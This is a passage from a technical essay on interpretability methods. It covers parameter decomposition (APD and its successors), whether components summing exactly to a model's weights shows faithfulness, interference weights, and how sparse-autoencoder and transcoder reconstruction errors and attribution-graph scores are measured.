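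Braun and colleagues call their faithfulness criterion stricter than the one used for circuits, and it is stricter for the full set of components. But an exact sum doesn't show whether a subset of the components gives the right output. For example, the row split sums exactly to the two-neuron layer's weights, but neither row alone gives the right output on a name.

Minimality also changed. Wang and colleagues test whether each head matters anywhere, but they don't limit how many heads a circuit has. APD limits how many components each input uses, and the researcher picks that limit in advance. Because the limit applies to each input separately, two inputs could use three components each with none in common. When Filan asked why the total shouldn't count instead, Sharkey said that the aim is to keep the total low too. He expects training to make inputs share components when the model handles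 them with the same mechanism, though no term in the loss directly requires this.

Completeness has no replacement, though Braun and colleagues do define what it means for a component to be inactive, and their definition resembles it in some respects. Matching the output with all the inactive components gone is not enough. The output should also stay the same when the inactive components are partly removed, in any combination. The following split of the two-neuron layer shows why:

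$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\3&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-3&-1\\-3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix alone gives the correct output on a name, (2, 4), and the second alone gives the correct output on a date, (4, 2). The sum is exact, and the one component needed in each case has rank one. But neither of these two matrices uses the second input, which is the only thing that distinguishes a name from a date, so neither reflects how the layer works. The sum is still exact because the third matrix makes up the difference. On a name it contributes (−4, −2), which cancels the second matrix's (4, 2). Removing only the second matrix therefore leaves (−2, 2), which the ReLU turns into the wrong output, (0, 2).

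Braun and colleagues give a general version of this example, with any number of unrelated specialists and one last component that makes the total correct. APD has some protection against this, because all three matrices above have the same attribution on a name, so APD could not use attribution to pick the right one. But APD doesn't test the combinations during training, because there are too many. Later methods sample them or search for the most damaging ones.

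This requirement concerns parts outside the active set, whereas a completeness test removes parts inside the circuit. A backup head that matters only after other heads fail could count as inactive in APD, but a completeness test would reveal it.

### Removing weights instead of activations

APD removes a component by setting its weights to zero, which might seem to cause the same noisy results that Wang and colleagues got from setting activations to zero.

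Setting an inactive component's weights to zero shouldn't disrupt the model. B's weights already cancel when the input is a name, so later layers receive the same numbers with or without B. Using zero also fits the idea that the components sum to the model's weights. If removing a component left some average weights behind, no component would explain them. Braun and colleagues call the zero vector a "null mechanism", at the opposite end of a scale from the full set of weights, which does everything the model does.

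Removing A on a name, where it is active, sets its output to zero. The layer then contributes nothing, and later layers may never have received such an input in training. The resulting damage shows that the model needed A in that setting, but its size may overstate how much of the task A performs.

The two kinds of knockout also differ in what the explanation has to include. Average activations still carry some information, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. If weights are set to zero instead, some component has to supply that information and count as active whenever the model uses it. APD makes an exception for biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. Braun and colleagues put all the biases in one component that is always active, and left decomposing them for later work.

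### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which stores five features in two dimensions and then tries to recover them:

$$\hat{x}=\text{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

$W$ has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction that represents one feature. If only the third feature is present, the other four columns are multiplied by zero. One could then replace $W$ with a matrix that keeps the third column and has zeros everywhere else. This removes the interference that the third feature causes in the other four outputs, but the bias and the ReLU already filtered out most of it.

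There are five such matrices, one per column. They sum to $W$, each has rank one, and an input with one feature needs only one of them, so they meet all three criteria. A standard singular value decomposition cannot produce them, because it splits a matrix of this shape into at most two pieces.

Braun and colleagues compared each column of $W$ with the component that matched it best:

| Model | Cosine similarity (1 = same direction) | Component's length relative to the true column |
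|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The directions are nearly perfect, but the columns are 7 to 11 per cent too short, which Braun and colleagues call shrinkage. Since the components still sum to $W$, the missing length must be in other components. They suspect that each component picked up small amounts of other features' columns to reproduce the interference in the target model's output. This doesn't affect the faithfulness loss, because moving weight from one component to another leaves the sum unchanged.

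Getting these results took a lot of tuning, especially for the smaller model. Sharkey says on AXRP that the team chose $k$ by searching for values that recovered the mechanisms they already knew were there. So the losses can lead to the right decomposition, but these experiments don't show that a researcher could find it without already knowing it.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

A harder test used a network with 100 inputs, nearly all of them zero at any one time. For each input $x_i$, the network had to output $x_i+\text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual stream carried $x_i$ to the output, and an MLP with 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLU functions. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation, because the network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

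APD decomposed the MLP's weights and found components for all 100 functions, each using much the same neurons as the target model did for that function. To check that the components were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The output usually changed little if they spared the components for the inputs that were present, but the error rose sharply if they removed those components too. This partly tests their definition of inactivity, since it removes many random combinations of components that should not matter.

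Some components failed this test because they also carried part of a second function, so removing them did noticeable damage when that function's input was present. It was hard to choose a value of $k$, the average number of active components per input, that avoided such problems. When $k$ was 1.28, more components could often be active than there were functions to compute, and APD spread some functions over several components. When $k$ was 1, more components carried two complete functions. In a version of the network with 25 neurons in each of two layers, Braun and colleagues largely avoided both errors by restricting each component to rank one in each layer.

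The target model may not have been doing what researchers thought. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) traces its good performance to a side effect of the residual stream. The network gives each input a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the other 99 outputs. The MLP can lower its error by correcting these leaks as well as by computing ReLUs.

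A simple solution to the original task would give 50 functions one neuron each and ignore the other 50, for an average error of about 0.083 per function. The trained network reached about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues rewrote the task to control the leaks separately, and found that the trained network's advantage grew with the size of the leaks, up to a point, and vanished without them. To test whether the leaks had only helped training find a clever solution, they also took a network trained with leaks and continued training it on the clean task. Its error immediately rose to at least the simple solution's level. They have not fully worked out how the network operates.

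This criticism is about the target model, so APD's components may still accurately describe which weights the network uses for each input. But if the MLP is mostly correcting leaks, the 100 ReLU functions are not a reliable ground truth, and APD's success in matching them is weaker evidence that it finds a network's true mechanisms. A later version of the network removes the residual stream and trains on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalises large errors more heavily. This version learns all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each, so it provides the test of parameter decomposition that the original was meant to provide.

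## What does it show that the components sum exactly to the weights?

A researcher can check parameter faithfulness without running the model, by adding up the components and comparing the total with the target model's weights. Braun and colleagues point out that if the sum is exact, all the components together must reproduce the target model's behaviour on every input, but that a different set of weights could produce the same behaviour.

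For example, suppose one weight multiplies the input by 3, a ReLU sets negative values to 0, and a second weight multiplies the result by 2. An input of 1 gives 6. Changing the weights to 6 and 1 doesn't change the output for this or any other input. Components that summed to 6 and 1 would therefore match the original network's behaviour perfectly but fail the test of parameter faithfulness.

This failure matters little if one only wants to know what function the network computes, but it matters when someone combines part of the decomposition with part of the original. Combining the decomposed first weight, 6, with the original second weight, 2, doubles the output to 12. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which applies a successor of APD to small language models, favours the sum condition partly because it makes such alternative versions of the network harder to learn. The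 paper's training method also swaps in decomposed weights one layer at a time and penalises any change in the output, so it would penalise the first weight of 6.

### Any matrix can be a component

The condition restricts only the total. For any matrix $P$ whatever, $P$ and $W-P$ sum to $W$. Take a layer that multiplies each of its two inputs by 5 and keeps them separate:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&7\\-3&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}4&-7\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

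The first matrix on the right is arbitrary, and the second is the layer's weight matrix minus the first. On the input (1, 0), the layer produces (5, 0), while the two pieces produce (1, −3) and (4, 3). Anyone who took these pieces for mechanisms would wrongly conclude that the layer mixes its inputs in two elaborate ways that happen to cancel.

The same trick works with any number of components. APD's experiment on a hundred functions used 130 components, so 129 of them could have held random numbers and the sum could still have been exact. Even a lookup table, with one made-up component for each training example, can meet the condition this way.

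Even when each piece must have rank one, a decomposition can include arbitrary pieces and still sum exactly to the weights. Suppose a weight matrix has 768 rows and a decomposition can use 3,000 rank-one pieces. The first 2,232 pieces can be arbitrary, because the matrix left after subtracting them has rank at most 768, so the other 768 pieces can complete the sum exactly.

Gao and Gao call an exact decomposition in their own study an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness, and the same applies here. The exact sum is informative only alongside the other criteria, which restrict what each component does.

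### The remainder component

APD trains its components to sum to the weights, but they do so only approximately. The same is true of its successor, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), which replaces APD's full-size components with rank-one subcomponents but keeps the faithfulness loss, computed as the average squared difference between each original weight and its value in the sum. Training can still produce a slightly wrong sum if that allows fewer active subcomponents, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that the criteria can trade off against each other.

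The 2026 paper by Braun and colleagues makes the sum exact by definition. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), gives each weight matrix $W^l$ a remainder component:

$$\Delta^l = W^l-\sum_c \vec U^l_c(\vec V^l_c)^\top$$

Each product $\vec U^l_c(\vec V^l_c)^\top$ is one rank-one subcomponent, and $\Delta^l$ is the part of $W^l$ that the subcomponents don't capture. Together they sum to $W^l$ throughout training, even before the subcomponents have learned anything useful, so an exact sum is no evidence that VPD has worked. To judge that, one has to measure how much of the model's computation is still in $\Delta^l$.

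VPD discourages the remainder from doing anything. By definition, it never counts as important on any input, so the model should give the same output with the remainder on, off or partly on. Training tests this by scaling it up and down along with the other parts that count as unimportant on that input. If those tests came out perfectly, the remainder could contain nothing the model needs. They never do in practice, and a remainder can have high rank, which gives it room for more complicated machinery than any subcomponent. So Braun and colleagues add a separate penalty on its size:

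$$\mathcal L_{\Delta}=\frac1N\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of weights being decomposed. This is the old faithfulness loss under another name. It used to be what made the sum approximately right, and now it keeps the uninterpreted leftover small.

On their four-layer language model, they removed the remainder, kept all the subcomponents fully on, and measured the loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability. The loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the target model. The target model had reached 2.72 after about 82 per cent of its training compute. Late training improves a model slowly, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a lot of compute. The subcomponents seem to contain nearly everything the model needs for ordinary text, at least when all of them are on. This test doesn't show whether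 the few that VPD selects for a given input are enough.

A method can also leave much of a model's computation in a remainder by design. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the components that process chosen inputs, and leave all other inputs to one high-rank catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-layer transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the compute that the model's published full decomposition took. In a 12-layer model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs. This is a sensible way to study one task with little compute, but most of what the model does can be left in a single component that nobody has interpreted, much as an error node holds whatever a sparse dictionary fails to reconstruct.

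### When the sum is only approximate

Without the remainder, the subcomponents match the weights only roughly, and even a small error in a weight can change the output a lot. Suppose two weights are each wrong by 0.01. The first multiplies an activation of about 0.01, so its error changes the output by about 0.0001, while the second multiplies an activation of about 100, so its error changes the output by about 1. The faithfulness loss counts both errors equally because it compares only the weights.

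Small errors can also add up. If a neuron reads 768 activations of size 1 and every weight is 0.01 too high, its total is too high by 7.68. If the errors are the same size but random in sign, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.28. The squared error in the weights is the same in both cases. Averaging over a whole model can hide large errors too. The model Braun and colleagues decomposed has roughly 28 million weights outside the embeddings, and a single weight that is wrong by 1 raises the average squared error across them by less than one ten-millionth.

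So researchers have to judge the size of the weight error by running the model. The VPD paper recommends raising the penalty on the remainder by factors of ten until the subcomponents, all switched on, reproduce the target model's output with negligible error. Braun and colleagues say it is safe to overshoot considerably, though an extreme penalty can interfere with the rest of training.

This kind of check covers only the inputs it was run on. An activation that is nearly always 0.01 might reach 100 on some unusual input, and a previously unnoticed error would then become large. The guarantee about untried inputs comes from the sum being exact, so in VPD it holds only when the remainder is included.

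### What the exact sum secures

An exact sum guarantees that every decomposed weight is somewhere in the decomposition. A transcoder has no equivalent guarantee, since it can fail to reproduce something that the original MLP does. But the part of the sum that accounts for a weight may never appear in any explanation. VPD split the language model's matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, and only about 10,000 of them had more than negligible average importance. The sum also includes the other 29,000 or so, as well as the remainder.

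The guarantee also covers only the weights that researchers chose to decompose. Braun and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, six in each layer, and omitted the embedding and unembedding matrices, which convert words (or pieces of words) to vectors and back. The model uses one table for both jobs, with 50,277 rows of 768 numbers, or about 39 million of its 67 million parameters (nearly three fifths). Omitting this table is more reasonable than its size might make it seem, because for input it is already divided into one row per word, and each position uses only one row. For output, however, the model uses every row to score every possible next word. The decomposition also leaves biases whole, as does the 2025 successor to APD, although both methods could in principle treat them as an extra column of each weight matrix.

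Because the parameter components sum exactly to the weights, editing a component edits the model itself. Any combination of components is a set of weights that the original architecture can run. Deleting a transcoder latent does not correspond to an edit of the weights. Instead, a researcher can compute the transcoder's output without that latent and overwrite the model's activations with the result.

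Braun and colleagues tried this out on emoticons. One MLP matrix in their model has several subcomponents that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. A rank-one subcomponent reads from one direction, $\vec V_c$, and writes to another, $\vec U_c$. They kept the reading direction of one subcomponent and replaced its writing direction with a new one, $\vec U'$, chosen to raise the score of the letter "o". The new weight matrix is

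$$W'=W+(\vec U'-\vec U_c)\,\vec V_c^\top$$

The edited model tends to turn emoticons into surprised faces, ":o". Braun and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix, trained to do the same job. With 10 training examples, the adapters disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, they beat the manual edit on both measures. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable task, for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

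The exact sum accounts for only part of this success. It ensures that changing the subcomponent changes the weights by exactly the intended amount and leaves every other part alone. But the effect is confined to emoticons only if the subcomponent is unimportant elsewhere, which the sum doesn't guarantee. Deleting the arbitrary matrix $P$ from the earlier example is also a valid edit to the weights, and it leaves a layer that turns (1, 0) into (4, 3).

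*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) contends that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. The claim deserves some caution because the paper proposes a competing method. If the claim is right, these decompositions fail even though their components sum exactly to the weights, since the remainder component makes the sum exact whether or not a decomposition succeeds.

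### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

Any set of weights can be written as a sum. Parameter decomposition makes a further assumption, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Under this assumption, a network's mechanisms correspond to fixed vectors of weights, these vectors sum to the network's full weights, and subtracting the vectors that are unused on a given input doesn't change the output.

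The layer that multiplies its inputs by 5 shows how this can go wrong. Suppose it represents three features in its two dimensions, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. One might want a component for each feature that multiplies that feature by 5. Those three components sum to

$$\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which is half as large again as the actual weights. Shrinking each component by a third makes the sum exact, but the first component then turns (1, 0) into (3.3, 0) instead of (5, 0), and the layer needs the other two to supply the difference. The components can do their jobs separately or sum to the weights, but not both.

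A defender of parameter decomposition can reply that this layer has only one mechanism. A two-by-two matrix is determined by what it does to two different directions, so any matrix that multiplies the second and third features by 5 must also multiply the first by 5. No edit to the layer could therefore remove its response to one feature alone. On this view, a single component correctly describes the weights, even though a dictionary of the layer's activations could reasonably list three features. The APD experiments' model with five features in two dimensions is different because each feature has its own column of weights, which can be removed without changing the others.

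That reply works less well when several inputs meet at a nonlinear step. Consider a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. When $x_2$ is 1, the neuron outputs $x_1$. Without the weight on $x_2$, it outputs zero until $x_1$ exceeds 1. The weight on $x_2$ therefore affects how the neuron responds to $x_1$, so the two weights are not independent mechanisms. This problem arises only when both inputs are present, since removing the weight on $x_2$ changes nothing when $x_2$ is zero. Linearity is thus most plausible where few of the features that feed a neuron are active at once. It isn't obvious how often that holds in a real language model.

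Linearity is also a stronger claim than separability. Separability requires only that, for every subset of a network's mechanisms, some setting of the weights performs just that subset. Linearity further requires that removing a given mechanism always means subtracting the same vector from the weights. Suppose mechanism C slightly affects the output of mechanism A, and training has adjusted some weights to cancel the effect. The adjustment causes an error when C is removed if it belongs to A's component, and when A is removed if it belongs to C's. Each mechanism might still have weights that perform it alone, but those weights would not sum to the network's weights.

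Braun and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. Existing theoretical constructions for computing many functions in superposition add mechanisms together linearly, and satisfy the assumption up to small errors comparable to the noise that superposition causes anyway. This shows that a network *could* work this way. Their main experimental support was the random-removal test on the network with a hundred functions, but it is now unclear what that network computes.

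The evidence from language models is also mixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that Olah and colleagues questioned the assumption in 2025 and named APD as a method that makes it. The review also notes that VPD's trained decomposition only partly meets the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. Such a shortfall is hard to interpret, because training may have failed to find a good linear decomposition or no good one may exist.

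### Weights that the model merely tolerates

Another objection is that accounting for every weight may not be desirable, even if the sum is exact, because some of a model's weights may implement nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

They studied virtual weights, which measure how strongly one part of the model affects another through the residual stream. A virtual weight depends on the direction the first part writes to and the direction the second part reads from. If the word piece "IN" writes to the direction (1, 0), and the score for "utions" is read along (0.9, 0.4), the virtual weight between them is 0.9, whether or not the two are related. Accidental overlaps are unavoidable in their model because it has 4,096 word pieces and only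 256 dimensions in its residual stream.

In one real example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call a virtual weight interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. The model can tolerate this one because other paths through the network outweigh it.

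Many virtual weights matter very little. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one shifts the model's output probabilities, then removed those with the smallest effects. Removing 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1 nats. An explanation that described every virtual weight would be much longer but barely more accurate.

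Reading off a feature's largest weights one by one can give the wrong idea of what the feature does. In one model, a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code gets its largest positive inputs from the position of a word in the text, which suggests that it tracks position. But another path through the attention heads carries position information of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so the two add up to a roughly constant value.

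This doesn't count directly against parameter decomposition, because virtual weights are products of the model's matrices and not parameters themselves. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that removing one virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters, but they expect the same problem in products of parameter components from successive layers. There is no obvious way for the sum condition to prevent this. The overlap between "IN" and "utions" comes from the same vectors the model uses for its correct predictions, so one can't isolate it in a separate component.

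VPD can set aside *whole* components by giving them zero importance on an input. An exact sum requires only that the decomposition include interference, so an explanation of a particular prediction can still leave out the unimportant parts. But it is hard to decide which parts are unimportant. Imagine 100 unused mechanisms, half of which each add 0.01 to an output while the other half each subtract 0.01. Removing all 100 changes nothing, but removing only the fifty that subtract raises the output by 0.5. A strict rule that unused parts must be removable in any combination would therefore require the explanation to include all 100. Braun and colleagues prefer to leave such mechanisms out, and accept that the shorter description is mostly rather than completely faithful. That seems reasonable for most purposes, though someone studying a model's rare mistakes might want to include the interference.

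Even without interference, the explanation would not be short. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, Turner and colleagues found that nearly half helped the model's predictions on average, though many of the effects were tiny. They estimate that about 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, and that 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. The model is a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, but it has about 331 million virtual weights, so keeping 13.6 per cent of them would still leave about 45 million to interpret.

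## What does dictionary reconstruction error measure?

A sparse dictionary approximates a model's activations rather than its weights, so researchers first judge it by how close the approximation is. They can measure this in several ways, and the same dictionary can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### What a dictionary learns to do

Given an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength for each latent, then adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

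$$\mathbf{a}=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, the two $\mathbf{b}$ vectors are learned constants, and $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training lowers the sum

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2+S(\mathbf{a})$$

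where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ is a penalty for using latents. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study two common designs. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder drops every strength below a learned threshold, and its penalty grows with the number that remain.

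A transcoder's loss has the same form, but its first term is the squared distance between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output. The loss for the cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* sums these distances over all the MLPs in the model.

Error alone is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality, because using more latents can always lower it. In the two-neuron layer, the latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce every activation exactly, but they are just the two neurons. Researchers therefore report error together with L0, the average number of latents active on each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest dictionary that *Circuit Tracing* describes for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5 per cent with an L0 of 88. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the error was 21.7 per cent with an L0 of 235.

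### One per cent of what?

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the activation (3, 4) as (3, 3.5). The error is (0, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.25. The activation's squared length is 25, so the squared error is 1 per cent of that.

Squared error weights all directions equally, but the effect of a reconstruction error on the model depends on which directions later layers use. If the activation is (3, 4) and its reconstruction is (3, 3.5), a later component that takes the dot product with (0, 10) gets 35 instead of 40, which is 12.5 per cent too low. A component that takes the dot product with (10, 0) gets 30 in both cases.

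The choice of denominator matters too. The fraction of variance unexplained divides the squared error by the activations' squared distance from their average, instead of by their squared length. Suppose the average activation in the dataset is (3, 3.5), and the dictionary returns that average for every input. Its squared error on (3, 4) is still only 1 per cent of that activation's squared length. But it leaves 100 per cent of the variance unexplained, because its output doesn't reflect any of the differences between inputs.

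A more direct test is to replace the true activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as the percentage of loss recovered, relative to a knockout of the same activation. This percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the model's normal loss is 3 nats, the knockout raises it to 13 and the reconstruction raises it to 4, the dictionary has recovered 90 per cent of the loss. But a rise of one nat means the right token typically gets only 37 per cent of the probability it had before. The rise in loss is more informative than the percentage, because the percentage also depends on how badly the knockout damages the model.

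### What the error contains

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for imperfect reconstructions. Researchers may be bad at training dictionaries or may allow too few active latents. Part of the signal may be dense, or hard for a sparse dictionary to learn for some other reason. Or the assumptions behind the method may be wrong.

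Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, which they call dark matter. If it were just noise, it would be hard to predict. Using about 247,000 activations from each of several language models, they fitted linear functions to predict a dictionary's error from the activation it reconstructs. On activations left out of the fitting, these functions explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length and between 15 and 72 per cent of the error vector itself, depending on the dictionary.

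A linear function of the activation can predict some reconstruction errors but not others. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for the second coordinate. It reconstructs (3, 4) as (3, 0) and (1, 2) as (1, 0), so the errors are (0, 4) and (0, 2). This error is a linear function of the activation, and a new latent would remove it. Now suppose the dictionary has a latent for the second coordinate, but it responds only to values above 3. The error in that coordinate is then 2 for a value of 2 and 0 for a value of 4. No linear function fits this, because the error grows with the value and then drops to 0.

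Shrinkage explains at most part of the linear component of the error. The reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations, but if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, at a fixed L0, wider dictionaries had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, widening a dictionary will never remove the nonlinear error. At the other layers tested, however, nonlinear error shrank somewhat with width, though few dictionaries were available there. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

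Engels and colleagues suspect that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than linear error. To test this, they trained new dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of a Gemma dictionary's error. The dictionary trained on the linear part left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but modest, and they come from a single starting dictionary.

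The nonlinear part of the error still raises the model's loss. When the researchers added one part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, whichever part it was. They also tried to reduce the nonlinear part by searching for better latent strengths for each activation, without changing the latents' directions. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but hardly changed the nonlinear part. So the weakness may lie in the dictionary's directions or its basic form, and not only in how it computes strengths.

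### Equal errors with unequal effects

Reconstruction errors of equal size can raise a model's loss by different amounts. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Gurnee, who replaced activations with reconstructions and also with random vectors at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstructions raised the loss more. Gurnee called the errors pathological because, if the dictionary were merely imprecise, its errors might be expected to raise the loss about as much as random ones.

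Later experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, suggest a less worrying explanation. The gap disappeared when they pushed activations along the difference between two real activations rather than in a random direction. A model's later layers probably respond most to the directions in which its activations normally vary, and a random direction in a large space mostly misses these. Comparing the dictionaries' errors with random noise therefore made them look unusually harmful. They appear to be about as harmful as ordinary changes in the activations, which can still be very harmful.

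A low error also doesn't identify a unique set of latents. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting values, matching each latent to its closest counterpart in the other dictionary and averaging the cosine similarities. For a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction loss had levelled off by the 20th pass through the training data, but the dictionaries were then no more similar than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for over 1,000 passes and eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries' directions is still close to the random baseline.

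More training helps with this. On one layer of Pythia-410M, a language model, dictionaries of many widths ended up between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level. But a researcher who stopped training once the error levelled off could be interpreting latents that a second run would not reproduce.

### Error nodes

Errors build up when transcoders replace every MLP at once, because each transcoder receives inputs altered by earlier errors. *Circuit Tracing* tests this by counting how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the two models agreed on 50 per cent of a fairly hard set of prompts, on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

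That is too low for tracing how the model handled a particular prompt, so the method builds a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. It first runs the original model and records every MLP's output. Then it adds each transcoder's error back as a constant and holds fixed the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. On that prompt, all the activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

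The results appear in an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the errors, and its edges show how much each node adds to another. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher can't trace an effect back past it. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show where the refusal came from.

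The exact match does not measure how good the transcoders are. A transcoder that always returned zero would also produce an exact match, because its error node would contain the MLP's entire output. Researchers therefore need to know how much of the graph depends on error nodes.

### Two scores for an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* measures this with two scores. Both begin with a matrix $A$ of edge strengths, with signs removed and each node's inputs rescaled to sum to 1. The influence of one node on another along paths of any length is then

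$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The completeness score is the share of nodes' direct inputs that comes from latents and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back along whole paths to the prompt's tokens.

Suppose a token feeds one latent, which feeds a second latent, which feeds the output. At each of the three steps, 80 per cent of the input comes from the previous node and 20 per cent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, because 80 per cent of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because a path counts only if it contains no error nodes.

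This helps to explain why a cross-layer transcoder and a set of single-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores on one prompt (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths (an average length of 2.3 instead of 3.7 on another prompt), so errors can enter at fewer steps.

Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and the scores can count whatever they prune as error. For one prompt about an acronym, pruning at the default setting reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The simplified diagrams that people read often leave out even more, and *Circuit Tracing* deliberately gives no scores for them.

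This "completeness" score describes a single run with nothing removed, whereas Wang and colleagues' formal completeness test removes the same parts from the circuit and the model and compares what is left. The two are easy to confuse because Wang and colleagues also gave an informal definition, quoted in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, that a complete circuit contains all the nodes that perform the task, and a high completeness score sounds like evidence of that.

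The difference matters for parts that are switched off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which other latents suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing why those latents are inactive. By default, the graph leaves them out because it shows only active latents, and this omission does not lower its completeness score.

### Does the replacement respond like the model?

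A perturbation test comes closer to Wang and colleagues' idea. It makes the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compares how later activations respond. In the 18-layer model, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4 one layer after the change. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers.

Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but on this test they did not capture the model's response to change more accurately. The directions of their responses were about as accurate as those of smaller dictionaries, or slightly less so, and the sizes could be far less accurate. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause much of the error in size, in which case part of the problem lies in the local replacement model rather than in the dictionaries.

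The graphs did better at the narrower task of finding which latents matter. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. Some agreement is almost guaranteed, because with attention fixed, a latent's direct effect on the next one follows from the transcoder's weights. A more informative test is whether the graph also predicts effects that pass through intermediate latents.

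### Error nodes and remainder components

An error node and a remainder component both hold whatever the method failed to explain, so that the explanation adds up exactly. The remainder is a fixed matrix of weights, and the target model should give the same output with or without it. An error node is a different vector for every input and is never ablated.

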